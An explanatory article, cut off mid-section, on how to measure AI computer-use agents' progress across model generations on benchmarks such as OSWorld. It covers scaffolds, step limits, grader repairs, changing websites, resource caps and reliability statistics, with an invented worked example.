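# Measuring AI agents' progress on a fixed set of computer-use tasks across model generations, with few models and few runs

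## What is measured when successive models attempt the same tasks

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out written instructions on a computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. Developers release new models every few months, and evaluators track progress by giving each model the same tasks and counting how many it completes. But an evaluator often has only a few dozen tasks, time for one or two attempts at each, and three or four models to compare. With so few tasks and attempts, luck or a minor change in the test can change the count as much as a better model would.

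### One attempt, from start to finish

The main public example is *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. At the start of each attempt, software restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) to a saved state, copies in the files for the task and opens the right windows. The model receives the instruction and a screenshot, then replies with a few lines of Python code that move the pointer, click or press keys. The virtual machine runs the code, the model receives a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the model outputs DONE, or FAIL if the task looks impossible, or reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15. A script then checks the state of the machine. For example, it might compare the cells in a saved spreadsheet with the right answer, or look for cookies that the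 agent should have deleted from the browser.

Tasks are scored only on their end state, so an agent that fills a spreadsheet by writing a short program, without clicking on a cell, gets full marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed each task and estimated that agents could complete almost half of them with little or no use of windows and menus.

A *task* is one job with a fixed starting state, a written instruction and a rule for deciding whether the agent did it. A *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task. The *grader* is the program or person that applies the rule; in OSWorld it is the script. Xie and colleagues followed common practice and had the models choose among likely outputs partly at random, so two runs at the same task can end differently.

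The grader scores an *agent*, which is a model together with its *scaffold*, the software that connects it to the computer. A language model produces text, and the scaffold turns that text into clicks. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, a guide for programmers, explains that the model requests an action and the programmer's own software performs it on the virtual machine and sends back the result. The scaffold also shows the model the screen and sets its limits, including the number of steps and how much of the earlier history the model can still see.

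Scores change a good deal when the scaffold changes, even if the model stays the same. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* reproduces the results that OSWorld's maintainers had checked and published as of August 2026. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Xie and colleagues had judged 15 steps enough for most tasks, but an evaluator who kept that limit would have understated this agent's performance by 20 points.

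A *model generation* is one in a series of released models, placed by its release date. The *success rate* is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over the tasks. With *n* tasks, and *s* successes in *r* runs at each one,

success rate = (s₁/r₁ + s₂/r₂ + … + sₙ/rₙ) / n.

If every task gets one run, the success rate is the fraction of tasks solved. If some tasks get more runs than others, averaging the runs within each task first gives every task equal weight. For example, an agent that succeeds in all ten runs at one task and fails its single run at another has a success rate of 50%. Pooling the eleven runs would give 91%, because the easy task would count ten times as much as the hard one. OSWorld's graders can also give partial credit for a partly finished task, so its published percentages are, strictly speaking, average scores.

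### OSWorld and its published scores

OSWorld has 369 tasks on Ubuntu Linux. They use the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird mail program, the VLC media player, the VS Code editor, the GIMP image editor, LibreOffice's spreadsheet, document and slide programs, and basic tools such as the terminal and file manager. Of these tasks, 268 use one application and 101 use several. Thirty are deliberately impossible, usually because the instruction requires a feature that the program lacks, and the correct response is to report that. Eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often fail to load because of network or account problems. Evaluators may leave those eight out, according to Xie and colleagues' *OSWorld* website, and most do, so many reports give the total as 361.

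Most of the tasks are short. The median task took a person 111.94 seconds, though a good number took 15 minutes or more. The median task needs six actions, counting clicks, keystrokes and text entries; about 12% need more than 20, and 5% more than 50. In a six-action task cited by Epoch AI, an image is already open in GIMP and the instruction asks the agent to "fill the background layer with green color, leaving the object layer as is". A much longer task, which needs 104 actions, has the agent mark multiple-choice English exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

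Computer science students completed 267 of the 369 tasks, or 72.36%. Xie and colleagues recruited students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the applications before, so the figure measures how capable newcomers do on a first try. gentic.news, a site that tracks agents, is too generous in calling it a human-expert baseline. Some of the students' failures probably come from vague instructions and faulty graders, so the figure is not the highest score a careful person could reach.

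The best agent Xie and colleagues tested for their 2024 paper scored 12.24%. It used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and read the screen as a text list of buttons, menus and fields. No agent they ran on screenshots alone scored above 5.80%, and both figures are now out of date.

Anthropic's models give the clearest series from one developer. Its Sonnet models are mid-priced, and its Opus models are more expensive and usually stronger. The series starts with Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* gives the next two scores. The following three are also Anthropic's own figures, but come from secondary sources: AI Productivity's *Anthropic Acquires Vercept to Push Claude's Computer Use Toward Human-Level* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, AI News' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7 with stronger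 coding, vision and AI security* for Opus 4.7, and the leaderboard site Steel.dev for Opus 4.8. The series spans two versions of the benchmark, because the maintainers revised it in July 2025 and named the result OSWorld-Verified. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the company's scores before Sonnet 4.5 use the original tasks and its later ones use the revised set. The last column gives the maintainers' verified results, all on OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 100 steps.

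| Release | Model | Anthropic's score | Version behind Anthropic's score | Maintainers' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 14.9% | Original OSWorld | – |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.2% | Original OSWorld | 41.4% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | OSWorld-Verified | 62.9% |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | OSWorld-Verified | 72.1% |
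| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | OSWorld-Verified | – |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | OSWorld-Verified, revised scaffold | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 83.4% |

Opus 5 has no entry under Anthropic's scores because *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reports its computer-use result on OSWorld 2.0, a successor the maintainers released in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 has the highest score of any Claude model in the maintainers' results, at 86.0%.

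Agents clearly improved a great deal between 2024 and 2026. The rise from 15% to over 80% is too large for chance or repairs to the tasks to explain, and where Anthropic and the maintainers both have a score, their scores differ by no more than 1.5 points. The change in the version of the task set between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 also made little difference to the measured gain, which was 19.2 points in Anthropic's figures across two versions and 21.5 points in the maintainers' figures on one.

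The gains between individual models are less certain. Opus 4.8 scored 5.4 points higher than Opus 4.7, but gentic.news reports that after Opus 4.7 launched, a repair to the scaffold's zoom tool and a higher limit on reply length raised that model's score from 78.0% to 82.8%. If Opus 4.8 ran on the same repaired scaffold, which seems likely but which neither tracker establishes, the newer model accounts for only 0.6 points of the gain and the changes to the setup account for the other 4.8. The score in the first row also depends on the setup. Anthropic reported both 14.9% and 22.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* explains that for its further tests the company rewrote the prompt and raised the step limit from 15 to 50. Progress looks slower if the series starts at 22.0% instead of 14.9%, even though the model is the same.

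### Why there are so few runs, tasks and models

Computer-use agents are slow to run. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports timings for an agent built on Agent S2, an openly available scaffold, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the main model. Between 75% and 94% of the time went on calls to the model to plan the next step and check the previous one, while clicking and taking screenshots took little. One run that used all 50 permitted steps lasted more than 40 minutes. The paper also cites a task, double-spacing two paragraphs, that takes a typical user under 30 seconds and a computer-use agent 12 minutes. At 12 minutes a run, one pass through 361 tasks takes 72 hours of machine time, and five passes take 15 days. These systems date from 2025, and newer ones may well be quicker.

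An evaluator can shorten the wait by paying for more machines. The OSWorld website describes a cloud set-up that runs many virtual machines in parallel and finishes a full evaluation within an hour. This doesn't remove the cost of the model, which grows faster than the number of steps. Abhyankar and colleagues found that most agents resend the whole history at every step, so an agent that keeps every screenshot transmits 55 screenshots over 10 steps and 1,275 over 50. Developers reduce this cost by discounting repeated input. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) for repeated input to Claude Opus 5.5, against $4 for new input, but still describes repeated input as a large share of the cost of long agent jobs.

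Most evaluators therefore stop after one pass. Nearly all the recent entries in the maintainers' results come from a single run at each task. The table lists their standard deviation as 0.0 only because there were no repeat runs to compare. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% with a limit of 50 steps and 41.4% with a limit of 100, a difference of about nine tasks that hints at how much scores vary between runs. Extra steps could conceivably hurt an agent that undoes its own finished work, but chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

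Tasks are also slow to make, because people build them by hand. Nine computer science students spent more than three months and about 1,800 hours on OSWorld, or almost five hours a task. That includes about one hour to prepare the starting state and two to write and test the grader. The students drew instructions from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, had two colleagues attempt each task, and fixed the problems they found. Even after later revisions, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. At the same pace, an organisation that wants to test agents on its own software would need about 98 hours to make twenty tasks.

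Evaluators cannot increase the number of models, however large their budget. Anthropic, which releases models often, put out five Sonnet models with published OSWorld scores in the sixteen months from October 2024 to February 2026. An evaluator who follows one line of models from one developer gets three or four data points a year at best.

### An invented example

The data below are invented. An evaluator has twenty office tasks, each graded only as pass or fail, and four models that a developer released six months apart. Each model attempts each task once, with the same scaffold and limits, for a total of 80 runs.

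| Model (invented) | Months after the first release | Tasks solved, of 20 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 20% |
| B | 6 | 7 | 35% |
| C | 12 | 9 | 45% |
| D | 18 | 14 | 70% |

Each task accounts for 5 percentage points of the success rate on this task set, compared with less than 0.3 points on OSWorld, so a single lucky run noticeably raises the rate.

Each score in this table is uncertain. Model A solved four of the twenty tasks, with one attempt at each. If it attempted the same tasks again, it might solve three or six, and it might score higher or lower on twenty different tasks of the same general kind.

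The count rises with every model, but any of these increases could be due to chance. B and C are only two tasks apart, and two runs going the other way would have erased the difference. The five-task gap between C and D is stronger evidence of a real improvement, and the evaluator needs some way to tell how much stronger.

Last, the evaluator will want to predict how later models will score. From A to D, the number of tasks solved grew by ten in eighteen months, or 3.3 per release. At that pace, the next model would solve about 17 of the 20 tasks and the one after it nearly 21. Since the set has only 20 tasks, the pace can't hold for two more releases.

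## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

In the invented example, model D solved ten more tasks than model A. That could mean newer models are better at these twenty tasks, or better at office work in general, or only better suited to the scaffold the evaluator used. Before the first run, the evaluator should decide which of these claims to test, because that choice determines which differences count as error. An evaluator who decides afterwards will tend to pick the claim the results support.

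### These tasks or tasks like them

A company may have twenty recurring jobs and want to know whether an agent can do only those jobs. Its only uncertainty then comes from run-to-run variation, and it can reduce that uncertainty as far as it likes by repeating the runs. Most evaluators, though, write twenty tasks as examples of a wider kind of work. Their result also depends on which twenty they wrote, and they can't learn how an agent would do on the tasks they left out by repeating the runs.

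In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls performance on the questions in the test *benchmark accuracy* and performance across the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

One pass through a fixed set of tasks can measure an agent's benchmark accuracy exactly and still leave its generalized accuracy very uncertain. To take an extreme case, suppose an agent always succeeds at half of all office tasks and always fails at the other half. It gets the same score every time on any fixed set of twenty, so a second pass adds no information. But if the evaluator drew many different sets of twenty at random, the agent would solve between 6 and 14 tasks on about 96% of the sets.

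Real agents are partly like this. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, makes six runs at each task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Further runs would mostly improve the estimates of its success rate on the tasks with mixed results.

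The choice can decide whether a newer model counts as better. NIST compared 22 language models and found that the margin of error is wider for generalized accuracy, because it includes the uncertainty from which questions were selected. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed test but not on the wider set of possible questions. Extra runs narrow the wider margin a little by reducing the random variation in each task's result, but narrowing it further requires more tasks.

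"Tasks like them" also needs a definition. OSWorld's tasks, drawn from online questions and tutorials, roughly represent things people look up how to do that have a checkable result. An evaluator who draws tasks at random from a company's own support requests can say more exactly what they represent. If the evaluator made up twenty plausible jobs, the wider population is hypothetical, and any margin of error for it rests on the assumption that the next twenty ideas would have resembled the first twenty.

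### The model or the whole agent

Someone buying a computer-use product wants to know how well the whole agent works, and doesn't much care how much of its performance comes from the model or the scaffold. But for someone tracking progress in models, the scaffold's contribution is a source of error.

The error can be large. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) kept the model and 169 coding tasks the same and changed only how the scaffold handled a nearly full memory, by shortening old results and stepping in when work stalled. Tasks solved rose from 43 to 72. Lewis deliberately made memory tight, so this is probably close to the largest gain such a change can produce.

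However, a change of scaffold does not always spoil a comparison between models. It does so when one scaffold suits some models better than others. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for two scaffolds on a set of 50 coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one and 34% with the other, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so the gap between them stayed at 22 points. But o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, so its gaps to the other two models changed with the scaffold.

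*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often that happens. Its main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of results that researchers at Princeton University maintain. The leaderboard holds 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The paper also uses 13 benchmarks from a second collection, the Harbor Index, to check its results for all benchmarks pooled.

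Their method splits the variation in results into parts. Some models are better whatever the task or scaffold. Some tasks are harder for everyone, and some scaffolds help everyone. The remaining parts are mismatches: a model may be unusually good at certain tasks, or work unusually well with a certain scaffold. For ranking models on one benchmark, Hardy and colleagues define

reliability = M / (M + TM/t + MS/s + R/(t × s)),

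where

- M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds;
- TM is the variance that arises because different models are good at different tasks;
- MS is the variance that arises because different models suit different scaffolds;
- R is what remains, including chance;
- t is the number of tasks and s the number of scaffolds.

All of these are variances in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the models' observed scores and their underlying ability. The formula leaves out effects of task difficulty and scaffold quality that are the same for every model, because they don't change how the models rank.

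Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but not MS/s, because every added task repeats the same pairings of model and scaffold. For example, suppose M, TM and MS all have a made-up value of 1, and R is 3.29, the value the method fixes. With twenty tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 0.45. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50, while a second scaffold on the original twenty tasks would raise it to 0.61.

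When the aim is to rank whole agents, scaffold quality and the match between model and scaffold both count as part of what the evaluator wants to measure. All the error then comes from terms that shrink as tasks are added, so reliability is much higher. Four of the nine benchmarks show the pattern:

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Ranking whole agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
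|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| GAIA | Research with several tools | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |

Across all nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for whole agents and from 0.148 to 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark closest to computer use, has the most tasks in this table and the lowest reliability for models.

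These figures are imprecise, though they are given to three decimals, because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds from which to estimate how much scaffolds matter. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues also estimated how far two scaffolds would agree on the order of the models, and got 0.151 with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Estimates are also imprecise when there are few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied a similar method to five models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks, and the interval for its reliability figure ran from 0.000 to 0.879, nearly the whole possible range.

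The figures may also be too pessimistic for a series of generations. Reliability falls when models are close together, because M is then small, and many models on a leaderboard have similar scores. A series whose scores rise from 20% to 70% has a wider spread, so its oldest and newest models should be easier to put in order. This helps much less with neighbouring generations such as B and C.

Some studies have found that scaffolds matter little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in results, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the same model's scores differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance.

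A small average difference can hide large differences on individual tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in two scaffolds on 570 cases, three times each, and counted a case as solved if at least two runs succeeded. Qwen solved 75 cases only in the first scaffold and 59 only in the second, so the outcome differed on 134 cases but the totals differed by only 16. Some of those 134 differences would occur by chance even between two batches of runs in the same scaffold. Even so, an evaluator who changes the scaffold and sees the same total shouldn't assume that the agent still solves the same tasks.

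A claim about the level of a score needs stronger support than a claim about order. If an evaluator says that models have passed 70%, a scaffold that raises every model's score by five points can change whether that is true. Hardy and colleagues found that score levels were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and close to worthless on several.

### One scaffold for all or the best for each

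An evaluator who wants to measure models still has to run them in some scaffold. Using the same one throughout ensures that a change in the score can't come from a change in the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects coding results from different scaffolds. In one scaffold, the score rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4, a gain of 24 points. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, and the Opus 4 and 4.5 models from 73.2% to 77.6%. An evaluator who used different scaffolds for the older and newer models could therefore report a gain as small as 20 points or as large as 44.

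The argument for giving each model its best scaffold is that a shared scaffold may favour some models. *OS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on moving software between operating systems, found that no scaffold was best for every model. On its 91 Linux tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 10 with the scaffold SWE-agent and 21 with OpenHands, so a series run only in SWE-agent would have missed more than half of the tasks it could solve. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also did worst with SWE-agent, but did best with Claude Code, a scaffold made by Anthropic.

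The measured gain from one model to the next can also depend on the scaffold. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and replaced one model with a larger one from the same family. The gain was more than twice as large in one scaffold as in the other two, though the difference was no longer clear when they scored the programs on flights from a later year. They ran each combination of model and scaffold 52 times, which makes their evidence better than most. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models, but with one run at each of fifteen tasks, the gap grew only from one task to three.

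Finding a model's best scaffold takes runs, since the developer's own product may not be the best. METR (2026) compared its two general-purpose scaffolds with the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models, and resampled its results at random many times to allow for chance. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat METR's simple scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat a METR scaffold in only 14.5%. *From Evidence to Action* found that DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in the scaffold associated with its own family than in a neutral one, while the GLM model scored 6.8 points lower in its own.

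Trying several scaffolds also creates a bias. If an evaluator tries five on the twenty test tasks and keeps the highest score, part of that score is luck. A model tried with more scaffolds, usually the newest one, will then look better than it is. METR avoids most of this bias by choosing the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and running the real test on a separate, larger set. An evaluator with only twenty tasks can set aside very few, if any, for practice.

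For a small study of progress in models, using the same scaffold for every model is therefore the better default. Its limits, including the step limit, have to be loose enough for the strongest model. The evaluator can then rerun the oldest and newest models in a second scaffold, which takes 40 more runs in the invented example. If the gain from A to D is about as large in the second scaffold, the claim about models is better supported. If it is much smaller, the evaluator should claim only that the models improved in the first scaffold.

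*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) gives some reason to expect the order of the models to survive such a check. It describes a study by Ndzomga, who tested more than 70 model configurations in 33 scaffolds and found that the order stayed stable even though the scores shifted. This finding is in some tension with the low figures from Hardy and colleagues. The difference may be partly due to how similar the models were in each data set.

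Giving each model its best scaffold is right when the question is what people could do with AI agents at a given date. The evaluator should then describe the result as progress in agents, because better scaffolds will account for part of the rise.

### Which models enter the series

With only four or five models, adding or leaving out one can change the apparent pace of progress a lot. Published series are not a neutral guide to which models to include. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and gives priority to models whose results bear on judgements of risk. It lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measurement.

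Many charts of AI progress show only models that scored higher than every earlier model. All four models in the invented example meet this rule, so it would exclude none of them. Suppose a fifth model, E, comes out at month 24 and solves 13 tasks, one fewer than D. The rule excludes E, so the chart still shows a gain of ten tasks in eighteen months, or 3.3 per release. With E included, the gain is nine tasks in twenty-four months, or about 2.3 per release. Excluding E removes the only evidence of a slowdown. E may even be the better model, if D's 14 was a lucky result.

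The rule can also make progress appear where there is none. Suppose that four models all have the same 45% chance of success at every task, so that each solves nine of the twenty on average. Their scores will differ by luck, and the record can never fall. After four models, the record will average 11.3 tasks, an apparent rise of more than two tasks. The effect grows with fewer tasks or more models.

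It is reasonable to ask how good the best available model was at each date, which is the question a comparison of record-setters addresses. To answer it, an evaluator should choose the models by something other than their scores on these tasks, for example by taking the model each developer called its most capable at launch.

Including every release avoids the problem but mixes in small, cheap models that nobody expected to set records. If a developer releases two of those in a row, progress seems to stop. Keeping to one product line holds the models' price and purpose roughly steady, and is usually the best choice for a short series from one developer. But the whole series has to stay in that line. Anthropic's own OSWorld scores switch from Sonnet to Opus after Sonnet 4.6, so some of the 5.5-point rise to Opus 4.7 may reflect the change of line.

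The same model can also appear at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it works through a problem before acting. Hardy and colleagues treat GPT-5 at high effort and at minimal effort as two different models. Developers choose different defaults, so leaving the setting alone doesn't make the comparison neutral. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka set no level, both GLM models ran at their highest. An evaluator can run every model at its default, as most users will, or at its highest setting, which comes closer to showing what each model can do. Testing several settings and keeping the best score would again bias the results toward lucky runs.

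Finally, the evaluator should use each model's release date to measure how fast models improve, because the test date depends on when the evaluator had time. Suppose the evaluator tested model A three months late and the others on the day they came out. The ten-task gain would appear to take fifteen months instead of eighteen if plotted by test date, and the pace would appear to rise from 3.3 to 4 tasks every six months. The evaluator should still record the test date, because a model that runs on a company's servers can change after release. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used fixed model names but could not tell which build the servers were running.

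These rules also decide which points a trend line passes through, so the evaluator should write them down before seeing any scores.

### A question written down in advance

For the invented example, the written question could look like this:

> How much did the success rate on office tasks change between model A and model D? The twenty tasks are examples of the office work our staff do, and the answer should hold for similar tasks, so its margin of error will allow for the choice of tasks as well as for luck in the runs. The claim is about models, so every model uses the same scaffold, with a limit of 100 steps. We will also run A and D in a second scaffold. If the gain differs clearly between the two scaffolds, we will claim only that the models improved in the first. We include every release in the developer's mid-priced line from month 0 to month 18, whether or not it beats the one before,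 and run each at its default reasoning effort. We place each model on the timeline by its release date and record the date of each test.

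## Keeping the test the same from one generation to the next

The comparison covers models released up to eighteen months apart, so they all have to be run on the same test. A test can change a lot in that time even if its name and list of tasks stay the same. Maintainers reword instructions and repair graders, companies redesign websites, and evaluators move to faster machines. The tasks may also have been in the newer models' training data. Any of these can change a score by several points.

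### Repaired instructions and graders

OSWorld changed most in July 2025, when its maintainers, a University of Hong Kong group called XLANG Lab, released OSWorld-Verified. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent two months dealing with more than 300 reported problems. Some graders had rejected correct work. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone, so the team decided to accept both. The team also began scoring some document comparisons from 0 to 1 instead of only pass or fail.

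Epoch AI found that this revision changed most of the instructions and graders, and that about 10% of the instructions had changed again by the time of its review. But XLANG Lab says it mostly changed graders and reworded tasks only when it had to. Epoch AI may have counted small edits that XLANG Lab didn't think worth mentioning. On either account, scores from before and after July 2025 don't belong in one series. The change is easy to miss because the revised tasks replaced the old ones at the same web address. Many people also still call both versions OSWorld, so it can be unclear which one a forecast is about.

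Repairing a test's graders can raise scores even when agents haven't improved. Suppose that 36 of OSWorld's 361 tasks have graders that reject every correct answer. An agent that can do 60% of the tasks will pass 60% of the other 325 and score 54%. After the repairs, the same agent will score 60%. An evaluator who tested an old model before the repairs and an equally good new model after them would report six points of progress.

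Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks still have serious errors, so later repairs could have a similar effect. Some repairs would lower scores, though. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks to zoom out a little, but the grader accepts any lower zoom, including an unreadable 10%. Repairs probably raise scores more often than they lower them, because many of the reports to XLANG Lab came from companies that build agents, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. These companies have much more reason to report a grader that wrongly fails their agent than one that wrongly passes it.

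A few agents have scores on both versions. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) lists four, including the paper's own agent, also called GTA1, which pairs OpenAI's o3 with a small model that finds the right place to click. The maintainers' results, as Yutori reproduces them, add a revised score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one for GTA1 at 50 steps.

| Agent | Step limit | Original OSWorld | OSWorld-Verified | Change |
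|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 100 | 45.2% | 53.1% | +7.9 |
| GTA1-7B with o3 | 50 | 43.4% | 48.6% | +5.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 28.0% | 35.6% | +7.6 |
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 41.4% | 45.8% | +4.4 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100 | 26.9% | 27.4% | +0.5 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 100 | 42.5% | 41.8% | −0.7 |

These comparisons are rough, because different teams ran some of them and a difference of a point or two could easily be luck. The maintainers list the 41.8% score under UI-TARS-250705, which looks like a build from July 2025, so the last row may compare two different models. Even so, the revision clearly did not add the same number of points to every agent's score.

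The measured gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, differed between the original and revised tasks. It was 14.2 points on the original tasks (from 28.0% to 42.2%) and 5.8 points in the maintainers' results on the revised tasks (from 35.6% to 41.4%). Different scaffolds may explain part of the discrepancy, since the first pair of scores appears to come from Anthropic and the second from the maintainers.

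### Websites that change

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet. One task is to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend on TripAdvisor. The grader looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would make the grader fail every agent. XLANG Lab found that speedtest.net had removed an export button that one task depends on, and that other sites had begun to block automated visitors or require them to prove they were human.

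Changes like these usually make the test harder, so newer models look worse than they are. If 12 of the 36 or so live tasks stopped working, an agent that used to solve all 12 would lose 3.3 points. Replacing a broken site may change the difficulty again. For example, XLANG Lab moved one ticket-buying task from SeatGeek to Ticketek. It also began marking the tasks most likely to break.

Even the number of tasks can vary, because some evaluators include the eight Google Drive tasks and others leave them out. Xie and colleagues ask evaluators to report which they did. An agent that solves 70% of the other 361 tasks would score 68.5% if an evaluator included the eight and they all failed to load.

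### Machine resources and time limits

A slow machine can spoil a task before the agent starts. One OSWorld task begins with a document open and the cursor on the ninth line. The setup software puts it there by pressing the down arrow eight times, which works only if the word processor has finished loading. LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time on one of XLANG Lab's cloud machines. The lab has since made the setup wait for programs to open and tuned the delays for different types of machine.

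Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much machine resources affect an agent's success rate. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that has agents complete tasks by typing commands and recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped any task that exceeded the recommended amount, even for a moment, while the loosest had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a hundred times.

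Fewer crashes explain only part of the gap. When Anthropic raised the cap to three times the recommended amount, the share of tasks lost to machine failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate barely changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. When Anthropic removed the cap, machine failures fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra memory let the agent install large packages and run heavy tests that a tighter cap would have stopped.

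A memory cap can therefore favour some models over others. On one statistics task, some models start by installing the usual data-science packages, and under a tight cap they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the calculation from scratch and can still succeed. The size of the effect also depends on the tasks. Anthropic ran agents ten times on each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and found that giving them five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Most OSWorld tasks put little load on a computer, so memory probably matters less there than slow loading does.

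Anthropic advises readers to doubt differences under 3 points until they know the set-ups match. In the invented example, each task is worth 5 points, so even the full 6-point gap amounts to only about one task.

Time limits can also change. If the limit is in minutes, an agent gets fewer steps when the developer's servers are busy. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores vary with the time of day, though they haven't measured this formally. A limit in steps avoids the problem, but the evaluator has to keep it the same for every model. In the maintainers' results, even the gain from one model to the next depends on the limit:

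| Step limit | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 31.2% | 42.9% | 11.7 points |
| 50 | 43.9% | 58.1% | 14.2 points |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 21.5 points |

An evaluator who tested the older model with 15 steps and the newer one with 100 would report a gain of 31.7 points.

### Tools in the scaffold

A tool for running code can help an agent on many OSWorld tasks. According to Epoch AI, about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and a script can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. In the maintainers' results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% without such a tool. It scored 81.5% in the company Pointer's scaffold, which has one, but that scaffold probably differs in other ways too.

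An evaluator who adds a code tool between two generations will credit part of the tool's effect to the newer model. Leaving the tool out doesn't fully solve this, because some agents find their own tools. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 download two Python packages for working with spreadsheets during a task, even though its scaffold had no code tool. The machine's internet access and the packages available online are therefore part of the test.

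Organisations that run their own evaluations also improve their scaffolds over time. Epoch AI warns in *SWE-bench Verified* that it upgraded its scaffold significantly in February 2026. Scores from before and after that date are comparable only for models it ran again.

### Tasks the models have already seen

Once tasks are public, they can end up in the next model's training data. Freezing the test doesn't prevent this, and the longer the test stays in use, the more time there is for it to happen.

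The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024 after engineers had checked each one. In February 2026, OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the set, and it asked other developers to stop too.

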